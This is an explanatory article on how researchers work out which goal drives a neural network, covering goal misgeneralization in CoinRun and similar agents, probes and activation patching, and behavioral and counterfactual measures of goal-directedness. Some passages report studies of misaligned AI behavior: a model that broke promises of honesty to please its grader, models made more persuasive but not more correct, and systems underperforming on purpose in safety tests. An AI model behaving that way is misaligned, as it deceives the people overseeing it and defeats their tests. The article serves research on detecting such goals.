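# How to identify the goal that drives a neural network's behavior

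## What it means to ask which goal drives a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on a measure its developers chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers therefore do not automatically know what a network has learned.

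The question of which goal drives a network matters most for networks that act, because a network can act well in training for reasons that stop holding later. The intended objective is what the developers want the network to pursue. The operative goal is the goal that produces the network's behavior. A proxy is something that correlated with the intended objective in training and that the network may pursue instead. Identifying a network's goal means finding out whether it has an operative goal and, if so, whether that goal is the intended objective, a proxy, or something nobody thought of.

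### What training settles and what it leaves open

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. A network receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs an action, such as a jump. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. The environment occasionally returns a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Developers train language models in a similar way, but a process called a grader scores the model's outputs in place of the game. In the usual setup, the reward only determines how the weights change and is never given to the network as an instruction.

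A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. Let R be the utility function for the intended objective and R′ the one for a proxy, and suppose they give the same number in every situation that comes up in training. Then every policy earns the same total under both functions, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in the same way whichever function the developers had in mind. A network that pursues R and a network that pursues R′ both score perfectly in training, but they can behave quite differently in situations outside training where R and R′ differ.

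*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points to two factors that decide which goal a network learns when the reward does not. One is chance, such as the network's random starting weights. The other is inductive bias, the tendency of a given kind of network and algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Developers do not closely control either.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example that is less like a game. A model is trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It may learn to predict either correctness or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they make different predictions about code that fools the engineer.

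R and R′ do not even have to agree perfectly during training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent usually got rid of the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training rewards contained the information needed to separate the two goals, but there was too little pressure to use it. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

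### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration is CoinRun, an older and simpler example that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. In this platform game, a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so memorizing a sequence of moves does not help.

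In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. Then the experimenters put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Here R was "get the coin" and R′ was "go right", and both led to the same behavior in every training level.

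How often an agent picks up the coin is a poor guide to whether the coin is its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

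The coin seems to have had some effect. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. So the network could have learned to go for coins all along, but it had lacked levels in which going for the coin and going right led to different places. This fix is easy, but somebody has to think of the proxy before they can build levels that separate it from the intended goal.

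This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the network keeps the skills it would need for the intended objective, but its behavior fits some other goal. This differs from incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of a 3D world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which doesn't suggest a wrong goal. When they paired the same agent with a partner that visited colored spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed the partner from one penalty to the next. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a faulty reward, which was not the problem in CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases in which the goal that developers or users give a model is a poor stand-in for what they want. In the experiment it gives as an example, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people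 that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

The CoinRun demonstration is now old and used a small network that trained in about 30 hours on one graphics chip, but the ambiguity it exposed still exists today. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that may choose their actions according to what they believe the grader rewards, a tendency known as reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective. The CoinRun repair of adding training cases may not work here, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards earns full reward on those cases too.

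### Whether, which and how

People arguing about a network's "real" goal often conflate three questions: whether the network pursues goals at all, which goal it pursues, and how that goal is implemented inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the subject in much the same way in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

The first question is whether the network has a goal at all. The CoinRun agent may not have had one. It could have been following a rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way," which a network can do without representing any outcome. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave this open, since their definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the behavior be consistent with a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) treat coherent, goal-directed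 behavior as a prerequisite for worrying that a system will pursue the wrong goal.

There is some evidence that trained agents can rank objects consistently even when the training objective does not require it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color in a maze, most of them on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. After training on the second object, agents were still partly drawn to features of the first. These agents' choices are stable enough to describe with a ranking, but that does not show that the network contains a list of scores.

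Even when a network does have a goal, identifying which one is harder than it looks. An agent that runs past the coin might be moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues checked by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. That favors "move right", but one can keep drawing finer distinctions between possible goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse that heads for cheese and ask whether its goal is this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. They doubt that a measurement can settle such questions in general.

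The CoinRun agent had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead and was used to train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just short of the wall, but the actor went through the wall anyway. From outside, the agent appeared to have one goal, but its two parts fitted different proxies. Someone who examined only the critic would have misidentified the goal driving the agent's behavior.

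### Looking inside, and changing things

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the activations of a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. In 11 of those grids, the high values marked the location of the cheese, even when the experimenters had moved it out of the corner.

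The network represented the cheese, which its developers wanted it to seek. Yet the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others. A network can represent something that isn't its goal. For example, it has to represent walls to navigate well, but it doesn't seek them. Representing the cheese may be useful for many reasons, such as finding it once the mouse is near the corner, while something else determines where the mouse goes.

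The same caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A probe can show only that the information is present. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model text maps of a grid, with instructions to reach a goal square, and trained probes to tell from the activations what each cell contained. On 11 by 11 grids, their better probe got 75.7% of cells right and placed the model's own position and the goal roughly where they belonged, while a simpler, linear probe got 39.1% right. They conclude that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form. They may well be right, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats an older warning that a complex probe may pick out features the network never uses.

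To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change something and watch what else changes. A deliberate change of this kind, to part of the system or to its surroundings, is an intervention, and moving the coin was one example. Mini and colleagues made a much smaller intervention when they set a single activation in one of the cheese-tracking grids to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the corresponding spot in the maze and left the real cheese alone, though this did not work for every spot.

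Activation patching is an intervention that overwrites some of a network's activations with ones saved from the same network's run on a different input, to observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the copied activation carries enough of the difference between the two runs to affect the answer.

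Mini and colleagues patched the 11 cheese-tracking grids in 200 mazes, replacing their values with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the new values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The grids therefore influence the mouse's choice, but they are far from the only influence. Arghal and colleagues patched a single layer of their language model, at the positions where they had trained their probes, and saw no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched all layers at once.

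An intervention can also target what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues took a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, and trained two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In a coding task that forced a choice between finishing and being honest, the first copy broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time and the second 9%. The first copy sometimes acknowledged the conflict between the grader and leadership in its written reasoning, but it mostly did what it believed the grader would reward.

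### Three criteria and a doubt

Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of evidence determines whether a network has a goal. Under the behavioral criterion, a network has the goal that best predicts what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a numerical measure based on this criterion.

Under the counterfactual criterion, a network has a goal if its behavior would change in a way that fits that goal when outcomes, or its beliefs about them, change. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants but would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Their growth therefore counts as her goal.

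Under the mechanistic criterion, a network has a goal if an internal variable represents an outcome and steers the network's actions toward it. This criterion fits naturally with goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that causes its behavior.

Goal reductionists deny that a goal drives a network's behavior. They hold that statements about goals only summarize many learned behaviors, so "the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right" is a short description of how the agent moved.

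## Behavioral definitions: the goal is what best predicts the actions

Under the behavioral criterion, a network's goal is whichever goal best predicts its actions, even if nothing inside the network looks like a goal. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right.

### The intentional stance

The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's makeup. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what such an agent would do given its beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Dennett's example of a chess program. It is usually more practical to predict the next move by supposing that the program wants to protect its queen than by tracing its calculations.

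On a weaker reading, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adopts, the intentional stance is a useful method of prediction and implies nothing about the program's nature. A stronger reading, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls interpretationism and attributes to Dennett and Donald Davidson, is a theory of what desires are. It holds that having beliefs and desires just is behaving in a way that they make rational sense of. Dennett wrote that a system whose behavior the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this reading, there is no further fact about whether the chess program really wants to protect its queen.

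One reason to take the stronger reading seriously is that people ascribe goals to each other and to animals by watching what they do, and hardly ever by inspecting neurons. A goal can also connect actions that otherwise look unrelated. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a language-model-based agent that plans a party. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations during the day or explain why a party gradually takes shape.

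Interpretationism is attractive for language models because it doesn't require finding a desire among the weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system's attitudes depend on patterns in its behavior as a whole, and that no particular internal state has to correspond to each attitude. The behavior must still form a pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and answer only tentatively.

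One reason for caution about the intentional stance is that it requires attributing beliefs as well as desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model does something surprising, an observer may have been wrong about its goal, its beliefs, or whether it was playing a role.

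In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by describing these models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but only as a stipulation about a new word. Congdon's example of a quasi-desire is the apparent wish of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. Quasi-desires are probably enough for someone who only wants to predict what a network will do, but they don't explain what causes the emails.

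### Agents and devices

Judging how well a goal predicts behavior requires an alternative to compare it with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" description names a function that the system optimizes, and the observer has to work out which actions would optimize it.

Any system can be described by its mechanism or by a goal, but one description may be much simpler than the other. Physics is simpler for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" needs an added explanation of why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it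 wants to win at Go" is very short. This is true even when the network plays without searching ahead, so the intentional stance can be the simpler way to describe a purely reactive system.

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule to update on the observed actions. If A is the probability of those actions under the agent descriptions, taken together, and D is their probability under the device descriptions, then the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

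They tried this on a marker that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at some rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

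| What the marker does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct trip to the balloon favors "agent" by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy trip favors it even more strongly, since that balloon is hard to reach by accident. A simple reactive rule predicts wall-following far better than any of the four goals, although the movement looks purposeful. An onlooker might say that the marker wants to avoid walls, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation because Orseau and colleagues did not include "avoid walls" among the allowed goals.

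Changing the candidate descriptions can reverse the classification. In another run, the marker headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device descriptions scored better (64.5) than the agent descriptions (92.1), so the marker was classified as a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the hypothetical agent change its goal partway, the agent score for the same moves improved to 30.3, and the marker was classified as an agent.

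### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, grades how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts the system's decisions by assuming it optimizes a given utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a model of how an agent with that utility function would behave. A model of perfect behavior would be too strict, since an agent can pursue a goal badly. So for every average utility that an agent could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that attains it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. The resulting model assumes something about how well the agent does and nothing else about how it acts. For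 a single decision, it gives each action the probability

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(a)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a, and U(action) is the utility to expect from that action in the current situation. In tasks with many steps, a value that also counts later consequences takes the place of U.

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the model picks better actions more often, and in the limit it always picks the best. A negative β describes a system that steers away from high utility. MEG uses whichever β makes the observed decisions most probable, and the score is

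MEG = average of Σ [log P(action) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

A mouse is in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β gives the model the same average utility as the real mouse, so the model must also go to the cheese 80% of the time. That means exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, which gives exp(2β) = 4 and β = log 2.

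The model's average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½, about −0.69. The difference is 0.19, and this is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese allows perfect prediction, with a log probability of 0, and scores the maximum of 0.69. (The maximum happens to equal β in the first case, which has no significance.)

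The score is best understood as an amount of evidence. A single decision by the first mouse provides little, but ten such decisions give a total score of about 1.9, which favors "it is after the cheese" over "it moves at random" by roughly 7 to 1.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has three properties that such a measure should have. The first is that it does not change when the utility function is multiplied by a nonzero constant or has a constant added to it. Utility functions that differ only by a positive factor and an added constant express the same preferences, so they should get the same score. Simpler methods lack this property. With β fixed at 1, for example, doubling U raises the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG stays the same because the best β halves when U doubles.

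The score is 0 for random behavior and for any outcome that the system's decisions can't affect. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log n over all decisions, when the system always takes the uniquely best action.

The constant in the first property may be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A high score therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behavior, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score instead.

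### Final goals and steps on the way

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a class of them for the one with the highest score. Under the behavioral criterion, that function is the system's goal. The observer must still decide which outcomes the functions may depend on, and a theorem about what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals shows how much this choice matters.

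The theorem states that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome T only through an earlier outcome S, then the system scores at least as high for S as for T. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the T outcomes that follow from it. The new function assigns every policy the same expected utility as the old one, so it makes the same predictions about the system's behavior.

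MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage. An agent that is goal-directed toward the state of the world next week must also be goal-directed toward its state tomorrow, so researchers needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to detect that the agent pursues something. But this also makes the score less useful for identifying the goal, because a final goal can never score higher than an intermediate step through which all of the agent's influence passes. If a company's AI system earned money only to fund a laboratory, and could help the laboratory in no other way, "it wants money" would score at least as high as "it wants the laboratory funded".

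### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent one square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They scored policies both with this reward as the utility function and with a search over utility functions that a small neural network could represent.

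In one experiment, policies acted randomly some of the time. Their goal-directedness score with respect to the reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of actions were random to nearly 0 at 60% and above. The score found by searching over possible goals fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. Both declines are expected, since a policy looks less directed at any goal as it becomes more random.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is odd, given that the first policy followed the reward nine times out of ten. The cause is probably how MEG models mistakes. It assumes that an agent rarely makes a mistake that greatly lowers its utility, but these policies made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Fitting those mistakes requires a low β, which makes the model predict the good moves poorly too. A utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff can fit the same moves much better.

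The other experiment used policies that were optimal for the reward, but widened the goal region from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives lower scores, apart from a small rise at the end, because more policies do well on it and success is weaker evidence of trying. The searched score stays high. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. (With one square the search did slightly worse than the actual reward, which can happen because it isn't guaranteed to find the best function.)

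This is a problem for anyone using the behavioral criterion to check a network against its intended objective. These policies were perfect for the wide goal region, yet the measure scored a narrower goal higher. The narrower goal does describe the agent's behavior better, as Dennett's followers can reply, but a developer who intended the wide region would get a report of a proxy goal even though the system does exactly what it should.

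### When every policy has a goal

Another problem with any definition of this kind is that a system that always does the same thing in the same situation perfectly maximizes at least one utility function. That function gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, every deterministic policy therefore gets the highest possible MEG score with respect to its own actions. This applies even to a system as simple as a broken vending machine.

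MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by leaving the system's actions out of the list of outcomes, so the mouse's goal can involve cheese but not its own steps. This works well in a maze, where steps and cheese are clearly different. It helps less with a chatbot, whose actions are the text it writes, and they think that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. The researcher has to pick some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or whether a user changes their mind.

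The other remedy is to penalize complicated utility functions. A function that lists every action is about as long as the behavior it describes, so it is no simpler than the list itself. Orseau and colleagues use such a penalty in the general version of their theory, where each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability. Agent descriptions can still have an unfair advantage if devices are also penalized for longer computations, because the computation an agent uses to plan isn't counted. Everything may then start to look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by doubling the length penalty for utility functions. That seems reasonable, but researchers have to choose the size of the correction, since the behavior doesn't determine it.

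Even with actions excluded, the researcher must choose which of many outcomes to measure. If an agent is strongly directed at an outcome the researcher didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the researcher records an outcome in fine detail instead of as yes or no. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that all attributions of agency depend on arbitrary prior commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more modestly that a score measures the evidence a particular set of variables provides, and that a low score is not evidence that the agent has no goal.

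Finally, a score applies only to the situations used to compute it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment. More data from CoinRun's original training levels, for instance, would not have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and proofs show that behavior leaves goals underdetermined more generally. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how behavior changes under interventions might help distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

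The calculation is also difficult in practice. It requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough, and it may be intractable for systems much larger than CliffWorld, which has 40 squares.

### Unwilling or unable

Suppose a mouse wanders about and never reaches the cheese. It may not want the cheese, or it may want it but be unable to smell it. β allows for some incompetence, but a mouse with no idea where the cheese is moves at random with respect to it and scores 0, the same score as a mouse that doesn't want the cheese.

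Rajcic and Søgaard argue this point further with some odd cases. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse's random wandering is indistinguishable from an optimal search. The same goes for a stone, which can't move, and for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs. MEG is 0 in the maze because nothing the mouse does affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors count as equally directed at the cheese. This objection succeeds against reading 0 as "has no such goal", but it is much weaker against reading 0 as "no evidence either way", which is how MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading low scores.

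Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a remedy: measure what a model can do separately, and then ask how much of that ability it uses. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

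The tasks involve stacking blocks in a text-based simulation. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To test its measuring ability, Everitt and colleagues separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. If random pairs of blocks give towers of 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers are 17 cm, and the model's are 16 cm, the model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

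In another task, models are given the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also has them build the towers, but replaces 20% of their actions with random ones and interrupts them with unrelated Wikipedia passages 20% of the time. The last task combines all of this and requires models to measure the heights themselves. Everitt and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs per setting. These models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking.

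Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall only slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. The models that fell short usually took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but did not, and its towers were not the best possible. In another run, on the two-block task, the same model took ten measurements, eight of them on the two blocks that looked tallest, and built the best tower.

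The score separated a model's ability from how fully the model used it. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

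Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models were losing track in longer conversations. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, and the results were generally better than when the models managed the whole task themselves, so length is not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what it could do.

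The approach depends on models using their full ability in the separate tests. If a model underperforms there too, researchers underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible for stacking blocks. The assumption is less safe when a model could benefit from looking weak, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a system may fail a safety-relevant test for this reason. The approach also needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts researchers can test separately.

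Everitt and colleagues measure how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but not which other goals it may have. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage measuring a block ten times. A low score could then mean that a model has little drive to pursue any goal, or that it is pursuing brevity effectively.

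## Counterfactual definitions: the goal is what the behavior adapts to bring about

Under the counterfactual criterion, a system has a goal if it would act differently once its actions stopped bringing about the outcome, or brought it about in some other way. A record of what the system did is not enough to determine this. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as an agent could, so a test based only on what a system does may count it as an agent. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a company that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it.

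People judge each other's motives in much the same way. Someone who wonders whether a man visits his rich aunt for her company or her money can ask whether he would keep visiting if she cut him out of her will. His visits so far are consistent with both motives, just as the CoinRun agent's moves in training were consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right". The counterfactual criterion is attractive mainly because it can distinguish between such motives.

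### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have used a test of this kind on rats since 1981. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because training has tied the pressing to the sight of the lever, in which case it would press even if it no longer wanted the food. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing a goal-directed action and the second a habit. A habit in this sense is a heuristic, since it links a situation to an action without representing an outcome.

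Outcome devaluation tells them apart by making the outcome worthless after training. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment, by Adams and Dickinson. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Adams and Dickinson then repeatedly paired eating the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, until they ate fewer pellets. In a comparison group, pellets and illness came at different times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

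The final test has to omit the pellets, because otherwise the rats could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. *Actions and Habits* accordingly counts an action as goal-directed only if the animal believes the action causes the outcome and desires that outcome.

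Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or, for half of the rats, to do the reverse. The rats then had a single session in which the sequence earned sugar water. Afterward, eight rats immediately got an injection meant to put them off the sugar water, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to have that effect. The two groups had behaved alike during the session, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second action 6.9 and 6.5 times. The next day, in a test without sugar water, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the groups performed the first action about equally often. A difference as large as the one in the second action would arise by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

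A second experiment suggests why. This time all the rats got the injection immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats performed the opening action less than rats that had tasted only plain water. Balleine and colleagues think that a rat has to experience the sugar as unpleasant before its new value can affect the earlier steps, while a more direct process controls the last one. So an animal that acts for an outcome can still fail a devaluation test, because the outcome's new value hasn't affected whatever controls the action.

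Researchers can also devalue a food by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavor of liquid food for 45 minutes and could then press a lever that gave no reward. After limited training, they pressed less after filling up on the flavor they used to earn than after filling up on another. Each mouse took both tests, so general fullness doesn't explain the difference.

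Long practice can turn an action into a habit, but the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when this happens. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever, but only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions, in which about 1,054 presses had earned food. When rats can press throughout a long session, a habit can form after about 360 such presses. Habit formation also depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned it during a random half of the tones did not, although both groups earned the same number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is certain. Moving animals to a different place, or giving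 them unexpected rewards, can make a habit goal-directed again.

Habits are hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials per signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep responding to the signal for that wrist. De Wit and colleagues also warn that when someone does keep responding for a worthless outcome, the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than a strong habit.

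The test is therefore more informative when behavior changes than when it doesn't. If a rat presses less, its valuation of the food must have been affecting its behavior. If it keeps pressing, it may be acting out of habit, know too little about what pressing does, or not yet have learned that the food's value to it has changed.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes devaluation tests for agents built on language models. After training an agent through rewards, an experimenter would either set the reward for an outcome to zero without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. These tests differ because the silent change can't affect a network that has fixed weights and never observes its reward, whatever its goal is.

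### Systems that would adapt

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. Kenton and colleagues also consider changes in how actions lead to outcomes, and define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy to such changes.

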